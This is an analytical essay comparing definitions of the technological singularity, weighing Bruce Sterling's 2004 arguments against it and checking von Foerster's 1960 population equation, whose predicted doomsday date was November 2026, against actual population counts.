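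Yudkowsky thought the schools' core claims supported one another but their strong claims tended to contradict one another. The clearest conflict is between accelerating change and the event horizon. A forecaster who extends today's computing trend to 2099, past the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, is making a prediction that the event-horizon school says nobody can make. Accelerating change also conflicts with the intelligence explosion. Suppose a technology needs computers to double in power 20 times. At one doubling every two years, that takes 40 years. If superhuman designers cut the doubling time to a month, it takes 20 months, and a forecast based on the old trend is wrong by more than 38 years. Yudkowsky did not spell it out, but the intelligence explosion also conflicts with the event horizon, because the claim that superintelligence will follow quickly and stop only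 at physical limits is a prediction about what lies beyond the horizon.

His division is useful, but he was not neutral, and it oversimplifies Vinge, whose 1993 essay contains both an intelligence explosion and a horizon. The explosion school has since split too. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a version that needs AI to improve only software, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs better chip production as well. These would run at different speeds, since training a new model takes less time than building a factory.

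### Sandberg's nine meanings

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) found nine meanings in the literature. The names in the last column are Sandberg's examples.

| Meaning | What happens | Proponents |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | Kurzweil, Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of more | Flake |
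| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Superintelligence | A mind more intelligent than any human appears | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | Present knowledge no longer allows prediction | Vinge |
| Phase transition | Life or society takes on a new form of organisation | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen |
| Complexity disaster | Growth makes the system unstable and ends in a crisis | Sornette, West |
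| Inflexion point | Growth stops accelerating and begins to slow | Modis |
| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress reaches infinity at a finite date | Few, if any |

Under the inflexion-point meaning, anyone who expects technological growth to slow down soon believes in the Singularity. D. J. LePoire fitted logistic curves to the history of physics and found a midpoint of 1925, which would mean that the Singularity in physics has already happened. The phase-transition meaning allows several Singularities. According to Sandberg, the economist Robin Hanson found that world output over the past two million years fits three periods of exponential growth, in which the economy doubled every 224,000 years (hunting), every 909 years (farming) and every 6.3 years (industry). On this view, two Singularities have already happened, and a third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between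 nine and sixteen days.

Another model in the survey shows how machines could surpass humans without progress accelerating. Suppose that human abilities range from 95 to 105 on an invented scale, and that machines start at zero and gain one point a year. Machines would remain below the least able human for 95 years, then pass the most able about ten years later. People would experience this as a sudden leap even though progress never sped up, and anyone who defined the Singularity as accelerating change would have to say that it had not occurred.

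Believers and sceptics most often cite data on past growth as evidence. In *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, Sandberg (2011) thought that such data probably cannot support or refute two of the three schools, the intelligence explosion and the prediction horizon, because using the data this way assumes that a large process is already under way. He suggested watching instead for progress towards AI or other ways of copying skilled minds cheaply, because across his models this would probably lead to extremely rapid growth.

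*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) describes the Singularity as an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation. A definition broad enough to satisfy everybody is not much help, because farming also radically changed civilisation.

### One claim about 2026, scored three ways

In July 2026, Altman and Musk claimed that the Singularity had arrived. Whether this was true depended on which school's definition they meant. A few facts from the same year can be used to test the claim. By September, the best scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 had risen from about 5 per cent or less to well over half, and the Forecasting Research Institute thought its median expert was underestimating progress.

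These facts lend some support to the accelerating-change school's core claim that people expect too little change, since these experts apparently did so. The support is limited because two scores show only a rate of improvement, and at least three are needed to show that the rate is rising. Test scores also have to level off as they near 100 per cent. The facts do not support the school's strong claim, which would require producing and checking a smooth curve that predicted the dates of these results in advance.

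By the event-horizon school's definition, Altman and Musk were wrong. If the world had passed the horizon by July, forecasts made then about September should have been worthless. But the most obvious forecast, that the best models would keep scoring higher on the same tests, came true. A defender of the theory could answer that prediction had no reason to fail because no machine was yet fully superhuman. That answer would save the theory, but it concedes that the Singularity had not arrived.

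None of these facts is evidence for or against an intelligence explosion, because human engineers with more chips could have built a model with these scores, and so could an earlier AI model working alone. Testing for an intelligence explosion requires knowing who did the research and whether each round of improvement took less time than the one before.

So a speaker who leaves the definition open is hard to prove wrong. He can cite the test scores as evidence, and if someone remarks that life goes on as usual, he can say that he only meant fast progress. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Sandberg credits with first noting the three main groupings, saw this problem in 1998. He asked whether, if superintelligence arrived very quickly but people could still predict what came next, there had been no Singularity or one whose nature Vinge had misdescribed. Bostrom called the question purely verbal,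 but anyone scoring a forecast has to answer it before the deadline.

Critics can also exploit the ambiguity. Sandberg complained that the word led people to assume that every version involves a quantity going to infinity, and so to dismiss them all as physically impossible. That objection refutes only the last of the nine versions in his table, one that almost nobody believes.

### What the event-horizon forecast asserts

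The novelist Cory Doctorow wrote in a 2007 Locus column that after the Singularity "nothing is predictable because everything is possible", then predicted in the next sentence that we would cease to be human. Vinge had similarly called the future unknowable in 1993 while predicting that the human era would end. If the aftermath were literally unknowable, neither prediction would be justified, and neither would any hope or fear about what superhuman machines would do. Bostrom argued that if nobody can know anything about the aftermath, nobody has a reason to bring about the Singularity in one way rather than another.

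The argument for the strong claim is also weaker than it first seems. Yudkowsky illustrated it with the chess computer Deep Blue, saying that to know where it would move, you would have to play at its level. But a beginner who can't predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will beat him and that each of its bishops will stay on squares of one colour. The first prediction comes from knowing the machine's goal and skill, and the second from knowing the rules. Both kinds of knowledge could still be available after a Singularity. Physical laws would still hold, and Bostrom argued that if a superintelligence's makers had managed to choose its values, those values would indicate a good deal about the world it would create.

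Hanson attacked Vinge's comparison between people and goldfish. He argued in 1998 that a goldfish cannot understand us mainly because it seems unable to understand anything abstract. People can, so we might still learn a lot about a mind far above ours. He expected our view of the future to fade gradually, as it always has, with no sharp cutoff.

Defenders have a good reply to the charge that the forecast is empty, which is that they can predict the onset even if they cannot predict the aftermath. Templeton's own image for the event in *We need a better word than "Singularity"* was a blind corner. A driver with a map may know that a corner is two miles ahead without knowing what is around it. Vinge's window of dates is this kind of forecast.

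The reply defends only the date, though. The horizon claim, that people will lose the ability to predict, needs a separate test. One could collect forecasts on yes-or-no questions and average the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent would score 0.25, while one who says 90 per cent and is right nine times out of ten would score 0.09. The horizon claim would gain support if good forecasters' scores rose from 0.09 towards 0.25 on questions about the world after the onset, and it would be false if their scores stayed near 0.09 on a wide range of these questions.

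Even a sharp fall in forecasting accuracy would not be enough to confirm Vinge's version of the Singularity, because ordinary systems also have horizons beyond which prediction fails. Sandberg describes a model by Hamacher in which supply and demand keep adjusting to each other, and small errors in an observer's knowledge of the market can grow exponentially. If an error of 1 per cent doubles every year, it reaches 100 per cent in less than seven years, and measuring ten times more accurately extends that by only about three years. Such a horizon stays roughly the same distance ahead of the observer, so nobody ever reaches it, and it can exist without a superhuman mind. SF Encyclopedia reports the view that some version of the Singularity has already happened, since earlier cultures could not have predicted a life lived through the Internet and mobile phones. A defender of Vinge's version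 would have to show that forecasts got worse because machines had overtaken people.

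## Bruce Sterling's 2004 argument against the Singularity

On 11 June 2004, the American novelist Bruce Sterling gave a talk in San Francisco called "The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole". He argued that the idea had several faults, including the lack of an agreed definition. The Long Now Foundation, which Stewart Brand had co-founded to encourage long-term thinking, hosted the talk. Sterling knew the subject's appeal. According to *bruce sterling on the ai mania of 2023*, a post on the forum Less Wrong, he had "indulged his inner Singularitarian to the maximum" in his novel *Schismatrix*, a space opera about posthumans.

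The catalogue entry *Bruce Sterling on The Singularity* lists a surviving recording of an hour and sixteen minutes, but most of the lines people quote come from a summary that Brand posted three days after the talk. Unless another listener confirms a point, the wording may be Brand's. Even the text he put in quotation marks may not be exact. For example, he quoted a sentence about technology accelerating "beyond social control or even comprehension" as the first statement of the idea, but that is not how Ulam reported his conversation with von Neumann.

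Two other listeners wrote down parts of the talk. In *One for the Copper Tops* (2004), a discussion on the community website MetaFilter, a member called lodurr took the main point to be that the theory assumes "a lot of people and institutions let a singularity happen", and the second to be the lack of a clear definition. Brand wrote much less about institutions, so he may have left out some of what Sterling said about them. A blog post, *Science Fiction Definition via Bruce Sterling*, transcribes a passage on why novelists like the Singularity. Sterling said that a writer can use one to bend the plot any way he wants, like "the Gods on the plains of Troy". A forecast that can be changed as easily to fit any outcome is unfalsifiable.

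### A word without a unit

In Brand's summary, Sterling blamed the Singularity on "sci-fi handwaving around this magic term 'intelligence.'" If people fail to define their terms, he said, "it is very easy to divide by zero and reach infinite exponential speed." The last phrase is muddled, since exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time, but the comparison with division by zero is a good one.

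An argument with a hidden invalid step can reach any conclusion, as a well-known false proof shows. Let a and b be equal nonzero numbers. Then a² = ab, and subtracting b² from both sides gives a² − b² = ab − b². Factoring gives (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b). Cancelling a − b leaves a + b = b, and since a equals b, 2 = 1. The steps look valid, but cancelling a − b means dividing by zero, which is undefined.

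The suspect step in the argument for a runaway is the claim that intelligence will rise faster and faster as each machine designs a better one. Measuring a rate of increase requires a unit. Suppose three generations of machines score 10, 20 and 40 on some test, so that intelligence seems to double each time. Somebody else could score the same machines 1, 2 and 3, so that it seems to rise by the same amount each time. Both scales rank the machines in the same order, so without a reason to prefer one scale, nobody can say whether progress is speeding up.

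A defender can answer by measuring the machines' work instead of their intelligence. If the first generation of machines needs 24 months to design a successor that does better on some fixed test, the second 12 months and the third 6, progress is accelerating however "intelligence" is defined. The futurist George Dvorsky gave a related answer in *Bruce Sterling Thinks Artificial Intelligence Has Jumped the Shark* (2013), after Sterling returned to the subject that year. Dvorsky wrote that the Singularity did not depend on self-aware machines that mimic the brain. He expected it to come from highly specialised systems that would eventually operate outside human comprehension and control, and he considered computers that trade stocks in milliseconds an early example.

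Sterling did not stick to his objection. In a 2006 conference talk, printed in full by Boing Boing (2006), he said that computers are not "smart" in any useful sense, do not think and do not have intelligence. But if "intelligence" has no definition, denying that computers have it is as empty as predicting that they will get more of it. Twenty years later, he described machines by what they can do. He admitted in *State of the World 2026 with Bruce Sterling and Jon Lebkowsky*, the pair's annual online conversation, that he "didn't anticipate at all" a world full of "statistical-parrot entities" that could hear, talk, see, translate and make jokes (Sterling and Lebkowsky, 2026). Someone could have forecast any of those abilities in 2004 without defining intelligence.

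Sterling's objection therefore counts against the claim that intelligence itself will grow to infinity, but not against a forecast that specifies particular abilities and a date.

### Slow water and ordinary bombs

Sterling also said the idea was "showing its age", because it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. This was unfair to Vinge, whose predicted window for superhuman intelligence only began in 2005.

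Sterling next argued that technologies accelerate unevenly. Computer networks had "accelerated wildly", but water networks had not, and the world faced a shortage of water. One slow technology refutes the claim that all technology accelerates together, but Vinge's forecast required runaway progress in only one. A defender could add that superhuman engineers would then improve the water networks. They might, but they would still need land, money and permission to dig, and delays in getting such things could hold back a whole economy.

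Fast growth in one network can also put pressure on a slow one. In their 2026 conversation, Lebkowsky said that Austin, Texas, where he lives, was running out of water, and that AI data centres were adding to the strain on power supplies. He thought engineers could make the centres much more efficient, and that companies might be building too many of them.

None of this is a reason to expect computing itself to slow down, as Sterling had recognised a decade before the Long Now talk. In *Science or Fiction*, Sterling (1994) looked for the limits of the computer revolution, reasoning that no revolution continues for ever. (The text reached its web host through a mailing list, and the host had not verified it.) He concluded that physical limits were receding faster than anyone could pursue them. He said that engineers who could not build a chip a hundred times as big could link a hundred chips,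 or a million. Companies now train their largest AI models on huge numbers of linked chips.

Sterling then named the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses as earlier events that had resembled a Singularity. The bomb was sudden and seemed to open a new era, LSD felt world-changing to those who took it, and viruses multiplied exponentially across networks. By 2004, he said, LSD was "pretty much gone", and the bomb had "blended in with other tools and problems".

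Three cases cannot support much of a conclusion. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from a few cases when nothing else is known. If three events out of three became ordinary, the rule gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80 per cent, as the chance that the fourth will too. That leaves one chance in five that it won't, which is a high probability for an event that would end the human era. Even 80 per cent is too high, because the rule assumes that nobody picked the cases to make a point. Farming and industry, which Hanson counted as earlier Singularities, never faded into the background as LSD did.

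The bomb is also a poor example of something that turned out to be ordinary. In his notes for the 2007 Long Now talk, Vinge pointed out that between 1970 and 1990 tens of thousands of nuclear weapons might have gone off within days, perhaps without any conscious political decision. Past dangers seem milder partly because only survivors can look back at them, and few people would have survived those explosions to call the bomb one problem among others.

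In the MetaFilter discussion, KirkJobSluder gave a longer list of things that were supposed to make everything different: nuclear energy, space travel, doomsday devices, aviation, and a cheap route to Asia. lodurr replied that such technologies do reshape human life, but not in the ways or to the extent that people predict. The search for a cheap route to Asia supports lodurr's point, since it took Europeans to the Americas and completely changed life for the people already living there.

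### Waiting for a line on a graph

Sterling sorted reactions to the Singularity into five groups. Most people neither know nor care. Some are eager transhumanists, some wait passively for "the Rapture of the Nerds", and a dwindling number are terrified. A fifth group resists, like the computer scientist Bill Joy, who favoured giving up selected technologies.

Sterling compared the Singularity's proponents to computer virus writers, saying that both were loosely organised, passionate and basically gentle people whom the authorities could easily round up. He thought a curve had mesmerised the proponents. He imagined them asking why they should bother to motivate voters or raise funds when "we've got a mathematician's smooth line on a 2D graph".

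The charge was too broad even in 2004, when Yudkowsky and other activists had already founded an institute to bring the event about. Since then, believers have become very good at raising funds. OpenAI has aimed to build artificial general intelligence since its founding in 2015. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever left and in 2024 helped start Safe Superintelligence, a company named after the only product it intends to make. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture at Oxford on how to deal with the success of AI, and published it in *Import AI 458* with a short story about what a positive singularity might look like (Clark, 2026).

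Critics now tend to make the opposite complaint. Boucher and McAvan (2026) quote the novelist Charles Stross, who wrote in 2023 that Silicon Valley billionaires grew up on classic American science fiction and are now trying to make it come true. Some people who expect rapid change also want to influence its speed rather than let it follow a curve. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September, both with titles that imply people can set the pace.

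A weaker version of Sterling's charge still holds. Someone can work hard on a technology while believing that it is coming whatever anyone does, and then use the smooth line as an excuse not to decide whether to build it. John Smart, who has written about accelerating change for many years, told Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays* in 2026 that people are now working with AI on a new evolutionary transition, and that "It is not a cage; it is a chrysalis." He does describe people as working on the transition, but a chrysalis also develops by itself unless something kills it.

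Passive believers can still be right, just as people who expect an eclipse are right without doing anything to cause it. Sterling's account of the believers' psychology, if correct, is a reason to worry about their politics, but it doesn't cast doubt on the dates they predict for the Singularity.

### The Rapture comparison

The same difficulty affects the comparison with religious end-times, which Sterling made in passing with the phrase "the Rapture of the Nerds". Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison at length in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. He argued that popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others share a pattern with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In both, believers feel alienated from the present world and expect a transcendent new one, where they will live in purified bodies. For the technologists, the new body is a machine or a computer simulation.

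Some details fit the comparison with religion well. Kurzweil co-wrote a 2004 book subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. An essay about him on the Lifeboat Foundation's website said that the Singularity has "all the trappings of spirituality", since those who live right, in a just society, will survive to see it. The essay did not settle whether the belief was spiritual or technological. Sterling offered the less flattering explanation that the idea appealed to intellectuals because it promised that more of what they already had would make them "godlike".

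The usual reply is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Nuclear war also resembles a religious apocalypse, yet the missiles that could cause it exist. Rejecting a forecast because it resembles a religious one does not address whether its mechanism works.

The comparison to religion does give a reason to discount the number and confidence of believers as evidence. Suppose that longing for a technological heaven would lead 10,000 people to believe in one whether or not it was coming. Finding 10,000 believers would then not be evidence for the forecast, and an observer would have to look at the machines instead. Finding no machines close to human ability would count against the forecast, but that evidence has nothing to do with religion.

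The comparison also suggests a test. If the hope of escaping death drives the forecasts, people should tend to predict that the Singularity will arrive just within their own lifetimes. Armstrong and Sotala found only weak support for this pattern, which counts against the simplest version of the theory but not against Geraci's reading of the books.

### "A Singularity has no business model"

In the Long Now talk, Sterling said that the Singularity felt like an idea from the dot-com bubble of the 1990s and had no business model. He repeated this in an essay for Edge (2013), a website that asks many contributors one question a year. That year's question was what people should be worried about, and Sterling answered that they should not worry about the Singularity, writing that "it's just not happening" and that "all the symptoms are absent."

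The essay is easier to check than the talk because Sterling listed the symptoms of a Singularity. He wrote that computer hardware was not accelerating "beyond all hope of control". Hardware was still improving exponentially at the time, so his claim depends on what counts as losing control, which he did not explain. He wrote that "self-aware" machines were no closer than in the 1960s, which nobody can check without a test for self-awareness. He also wrote that Google, which had just hired Kurzweil, was a firmly commercial enterprise and would not finance a cataclysm that ended the human era.

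Google has not financed a cataclysm, but a year later it bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory. Sterling has since treated the laboratory's achievements as genuine. In *State of the World 2025* (Sterling and Lebkowsky, 2025), he remarked that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, had obviously not won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for "slop", the popular word for worthless AI output, which Sterling wrote "has commercial origins".

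Sterling's boldest claims were that a Singularity had no business model, that "no major power group in our society" wanted to provoke one and that nobody who mattered saw any reason to create one. Other writers objected within days. Dvorsky collected several of their replies and added that one leading AI researcher estimated that moving from keyword search to real question-answering would be worth roughly a trillion dollars. The journalist Kevin Drum wrote that if true AI never arrived, it would be because of some technological barrier, and certainly not because "nobody sees any way to make money out of it".

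The critics were right about the money. Sherwood News (2026) attributed its figure to OpenAI's finance chief in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. The two larger figures for AI companies in the table have weaker sources. Reuters relied on one unnamed source for *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, and Axios on unnamed sources for *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. Fortune took its figure for the chipmaker Nvidia from published company results in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*.

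| Company | Period | Revenue | Source and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | Over $20 billion a year | Sherwood News, from the company; unaudited |
| Anthropic | End of July 2026 | Over $65 billion a year | Reuters, one unnamed source; unaudited |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion a year | Axios, unnamed sources; unaudited |
| Nvidia, data centres only | Quarter to 26 July 2026 | $89 billion in three months | Fortune, from company results; quarterly, so not fully audited |

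The yearly figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are run rates. A company usually calculates its run rate by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve, so a run rate of $70 billion means about $5.8 billion in a month, not $70 billion already earned. Adding up the table's figures would count some money twice, since AI companies spend much of their revenue on computing that runs on Nvidia's chips.

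The revenue figures show that people will pay a lot for AI, but not yet that selling it covers the full cost. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That is more than five times the latest combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison is rough, because some of the spending has nothing to do with AI and many other customers will help pay for it.

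Sterling could answer that he said only that a Singularity had no business model, not that AI had none. That is still true, because companies sell help with programming, not the end of the human era. But a Singularity doesn't need a business model to happen. Global warming has none either, and it happens as a by-product of selling fuel. Drum made much the same point in 2013 when he wrote that a Singularity, if it came, would be a natural evolution of AI.

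Sterling himself had described a business model that could lead to the Singularity. In 1994 he observed that software companies would give away a program "just so that they can hook you on the upgrades". A company that makes its money from upgrades has to keep improving its product. If the product is an AI system, its customers pay for the repeated improvement that believers in an intelligence explosion expect.

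His claim about power groups has held up no better, partly on his own evidence. In January 2026 Sterling and Lebkowsky discussed the Tengchong Forum, a Chinese scientific meeting whose organisers claimed that 127 academicians, 77 university presidents and more than 600 entrepreneurs and financiers attended. A 91-page document from the forum lists ten technological visions for 2049, starting with artificial superintelligence. Sterling called the document a manifesto and thought its writers were sincere. Ruskin Teeter, another participant in the discussion, could not find the document or any evidence for the attendance figures, so the forum may matter less than Sterling supposed. Even so, six months later the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI were claiming that the Singularity had arrived, and it is hard to argue that both are unimportant.

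By then Sterling had changed his emphasis from a missing business model to a bad one. Sterling (2023), in *It's Here!*, an essay for *Newsweek*, compared the excitement over AI to Mardi Gras, with the penance of Lent to follow. In 2026 he complained that American science fiction had turned into market speculation, "mostly about supporting stock bubbles". He may be right about the bubble, though he didn't say when it would burst. But a crash in share prices would be weak evidence against the technology, since the dot-com crash ruined many companies without stopping the spread of the Internet.

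Sterling's *Edge* essay advised readers to "Be not afraid," but doubt about the Singularity is not enough to support that advice. Another contributor to the same collection argued that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a lifetime would justify spending at least 1 per cent of GDP on studying it. The exact percentage is arbitrary, but the reasoning is broadly sound, because people insure houses against fires that will probably never happen. Sterling would have had to show that the chance was close to zero, and he gave no probability.

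### A messy Singularity that nobody notices

Near the end of the 2004 talk, Sterling supposed for the sake of argument that some kind of Singularity did happen. He thought a few things were probably certain even then. The people living in it would not feel "post" anything, and most things would seem banal to them. There would be several Singularities on different schedules, and more would keep coming. It would all be messy, and people would still die.

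This fits a complaint Sterling made about his own profession in *Words for Webstock*, where he wrote that science-fiction writers like the future to be about one big thing because that is easy to describe and to sell to a publisher. Readers of *The War of the Worlds* are too gripped to ask whether the Martians did any test launches. Real technologies arrive after failed tests and still have faults that someone has to fix.

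The prediction of several Singularities has held up fairly well so far. GPT-6 Astra outperformed most mathematicians on FrontierMath, but its like-for-like score on ARC-AGI-3 was still well below human scores. Anyone who dates the Singularity by mathematics will give an earlier year than someone who dates it by adaptability. In 2004, a MetaFilter member, ook, imagined the social side of this: small groups would still understand their own lives but no longer understand one another.

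Vinge could accept most of Sterling's argument, because a messy transition with disputed dates would be the soft takeoff he described in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005). Only a takeoff within hours would be too fast for parts of the transition to follow separate schedules.

The claim about banality is weaker as an argument, because people get used to almost anything. Sterling said in 1994 that the powers of computers were already becoming commonplace, and in Sterling and Lebkowsky's 2026 conversation he said that a sense of wonder "has a short shelf-life". But if people would be bored whether or not a Singularity happened, their boredom is not evidence for or against one. The claim also assumes that people will still exist after a Singularity. Vinge's worst case was that the human era would end, and Sterling's remark that death would continue as "the great leveler" does not address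 that possibility.

### How to stop a runaway technology

Although Sterling mocked the Singularity, he partly sided with those who feared it. Brand reported that he sympathised with the resistance and said, "Human cognition becoming industrialized is something I actually worry about." Sterling also praised Vinge for a rich idea, since in science fiction it is better to be "fruitfully mistaken than dully accurate". The respect was mutual, as Vinge's 2005 talk listed Sterling's story "Maneki Neko" under the possibility that the Internet might come to life.

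Brand's summary does not define industrialised cognition, but it probably means thinking organised like factory work. Brian Slesinsky, a participant in the 2026 conversation, described something similar. He had found that an AI programming assistant finishes a task and comes back for another, which makes it tempting to keep it busy, and "you end up working at their pace, not yours". Factory workers have said the same of assembly lines. This can happen without superhuman machines, so the worry does not depend on the forecast that Sterling rejected.

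Sterling suggested three things that could slow a runaway technology. Scientists could honour restraint above dangerous discoveries, with a "Relinquishment Nobel". Commerce could destroy the prestige of science by turning scientists into mercenaries. Or a technology could destroy a few cities, and frightened governments would then impose intense surveillance and imprison suspect researchers. He allowed that benevolent non-governmental organisations might do the job less harshly.

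The first option has a precedent in Joseph Rotblat, who left the atomic bomb project in 1944 and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, after half a century of work against nuclear weapons. By then several countries had built them, which suggests that honouring restraint fifty years after the technology appears is too late. The third option might work, but only after the disaster it is meant to prevent has happened.

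Sterling's second argument, that science would slow down as commercialisation reduced its prestige, has not held up in AI. Companies now do much of the leading research, and commercialisation has brought the field more money and more researchers. High salaries and the chance to work on the largest computers can attract people just as well as prestige. Sterling did warn that commercial science would still be dangerous.

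### Brand's argument about shrinking horizons

Sterling ended by saying that the loss of the future was "becoming acute", and that people needed a vision of what comes next and the knowledge that more would happen after that. Brand, his host, had raised the same concern in a chapter dated August 1999, where he argued that whether or not a Singularity ever occurs, "the mere prospect of a technological Singularity changes behavior". He wrote that people already spoke of the near future in months instead of years and of the distant future in years instead of decades or centuries, and that they treated anything further away as unknowable. Haste then became a virtue, and conduct that might once have seemed reckless passed for "swift and decisive action".

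Expecting a Singularity can reasonably discourage long-term projects. Suppose someone believes that each year brings a 2 per cent chance of a change so great that present plans lose their point. A project that pays off in 30 years then has a 55 per cent chance of still mattering. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, that figure falls to 4 per cent, and there is little reason to start. Vinge agreed with the logic, writing in his 2007 notes that long-term thinking is impractical in a Singularity future "almost by definition". But he concluded that planning more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal in case the Singularity does not happen.

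Brand offered no survey or measurement to show that people behave this way. The best support for his claim comes from science fiction. Vinge's 1993 essay describes writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future" and found that even stories about interplanetary empires now lay beyond it. But ook, a commenter in the MetaFilter discussion, thought faster change gave writers more subjects and their stories would only go out of date sooner.

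Brand's chapter also contains evidence against him. He named Danny Hillis among those who had adopted Vinge's term, and Hillis was designing a clock to run for 10,000 years. In 1994 Tom McKendree, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft, drew a chart of accelerating technological change for discussions about military contracting, so at least one group responded to the prospect by planning. For his 2007 talk, Vinge drew diagrams that covered tens of thousands of years into the past and future, and he urged people to settle in space. These few people are unusual, and most believers may be different.

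A proper test would record how far ahead people plan, for example in their pension saving or the length of their research projects, before and after they come to expect a Singularity, and compare them with similar people who never expect one. The comparison matters because Brand published his chapter near the height of the dot-com boom, when people in the computer industry had many other reasons to hurry.

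## Heinz von Foerster's population equation and its date of November 2026

Sterling complained that believers in the Singularity trusted a smooth line on a graph. One such line appeared in the journal *Science* in November 1960, more than twenty years before Vinge used the word. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, to two thousand years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and his co-authors were two of his students. They wrote about people rather than machines, but they named a quantity, a date and a mechanism, which few forecasts of the Singularity do, and the date has now passed.

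### How cooperation leads to infinity

Biologists often assume that crowding slows population growth, because animals compete for food and attract predators. The result is a logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well. Von Foerster and his students thought people might be different because they can communicate. In their account, people form coalitions until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger coalition produces better technology, which makes the environment less dangerous and supports more people.

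In the fitted equation, the growth rate (births minus deaths, per person) is almost exactly proportional to the number of people, N. If a billion people increase by 0.5 per cent a year, or 5 million, then two billion increase by 1 per cent, or 20 million. Doubling the population quadruples the yearly increase, so dN/dt = aN², where a is a constant. Dividing both sides by N² shows that 1/N falls by the same amount, a, every year. It therefore reaches zero on a definite date, when N becomes infinite.

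To find that date, the authors collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. They gave margins of error of 5.5 years for the date, 0.14 for the 1.79 and 0.009 for the exponent.

Two other constants in the paper do not follow from its fitted values. The paper gives the population's doubling time as 0.445 of the time left until doomsday, but its formula, 1 − 2^(−1/0.99), gives 0.503. It also gives the constant in the growth rate as 5.5 × 10⁻¹², while the fitted values imply about 4.3 × 10⁻¹². Rounding the exponent to 1 may explain the second difference. Neither error changes the predicted populations or the date.

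### How seriously the authors meant the date

The exact day, Friday 13 November 2026, was a joke. The paper's margin of 5.5 years puts doomsday between 2021 and 2032. Even without that margin, 2026.87 is rounded to two decimal places and so covers nearly four days, from which von Foerster and his co-authors picked the Friday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe people would breed to infinity in 66 years. He wanted to draw attention to birth control. His paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population, and mentions heavy taxes on families with more than two children. It also mentions space travel, though the travellers would not be allowed to return.

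In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern presents more evidence from von Foerster's archive. He writes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and was a leader in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. In an earlier version of the paper, humanity was to "choke" to death, while the published version says our great-great-grandchildren will be "squeezed to death". In public, von Foerster always kept up the pretense that the paper was serious. He once wrote a withering reply to a letter that *Science* planned to print, and had to revise it in a hurry when he learned that the letter was a joke too. But he was sincere about birth control, and when a woman in Nova Scotia wrote to him about unwanted pregnancies, he promised to use what influence he had.

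The paper's subtitle makes an infinite population conditional on whether population "grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". In 1962 the authors answered critics with an article whose title, as Umpleby lists it in *Papers on World Population*, contrasts "projections" with "forecasts". A projection is a statement of what follows if a trend continues, while a forecast is a claim that the trend will continue, so the passing of the date refutes only a forecast.

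That defence is fair for the infinite population, but von Foerster and his co-authors also made claims that sound like forecasts. They wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and supported this by calculating how closely earlier rulers could have predicted it with the same equation. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. These errors shrink mainly because less time remained until doomsday. As a share of that remaining time, Charlemagne's error is about 24 per cent, Elizabeth's about 26, Napoleon's 14 and the 1960 estimate's 15. The earlier dates are also accurate only in the sense that they agree with the 1960 fit, since doomsday had not happened and could not confirm any of them.

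Von Foerster and his coauthors also forecast, with "considerable confidence", that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations. So far, this forecast has held up better than their population equation. Population growth has slowed, but not because of a food shortage.

### The equation against the count

The table gives the equation's result for the middle of each year. The United Nations figures for 1960 and 1987 come from FindEasy, which lists those as the years when the population reached three and five billion. The 2026 figure comes from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

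| Year | Equation | United Nations |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | Just over 6 billion |
| 2020 | 28.6 billion | Just under 8 billion |
| 2026 | 479 billion | 8.3 billion |

The equation predicted 479 billion people for July 2026, almost 58 times the actual population. Even that many people would not have been squeezed to death, because the paper's figure for the Earth's land area would give each person at least a square metre until about eleven hours before the predicted population becomes infinite in November.

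The equation predicts biologically impossible growth even before November 2026. Women of childbearing age are roughly a quarter of the population. If each had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25 per cent a year, and the equation passes that rate around the end of 2022. Demographers saw this kind of problem at once. According to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), they pointed out that a population cannot double in less time than a pregnancy takes. One of them, Harold Dorn, wrote in 1962 that the prediction would be shown to be unreliable in record time.

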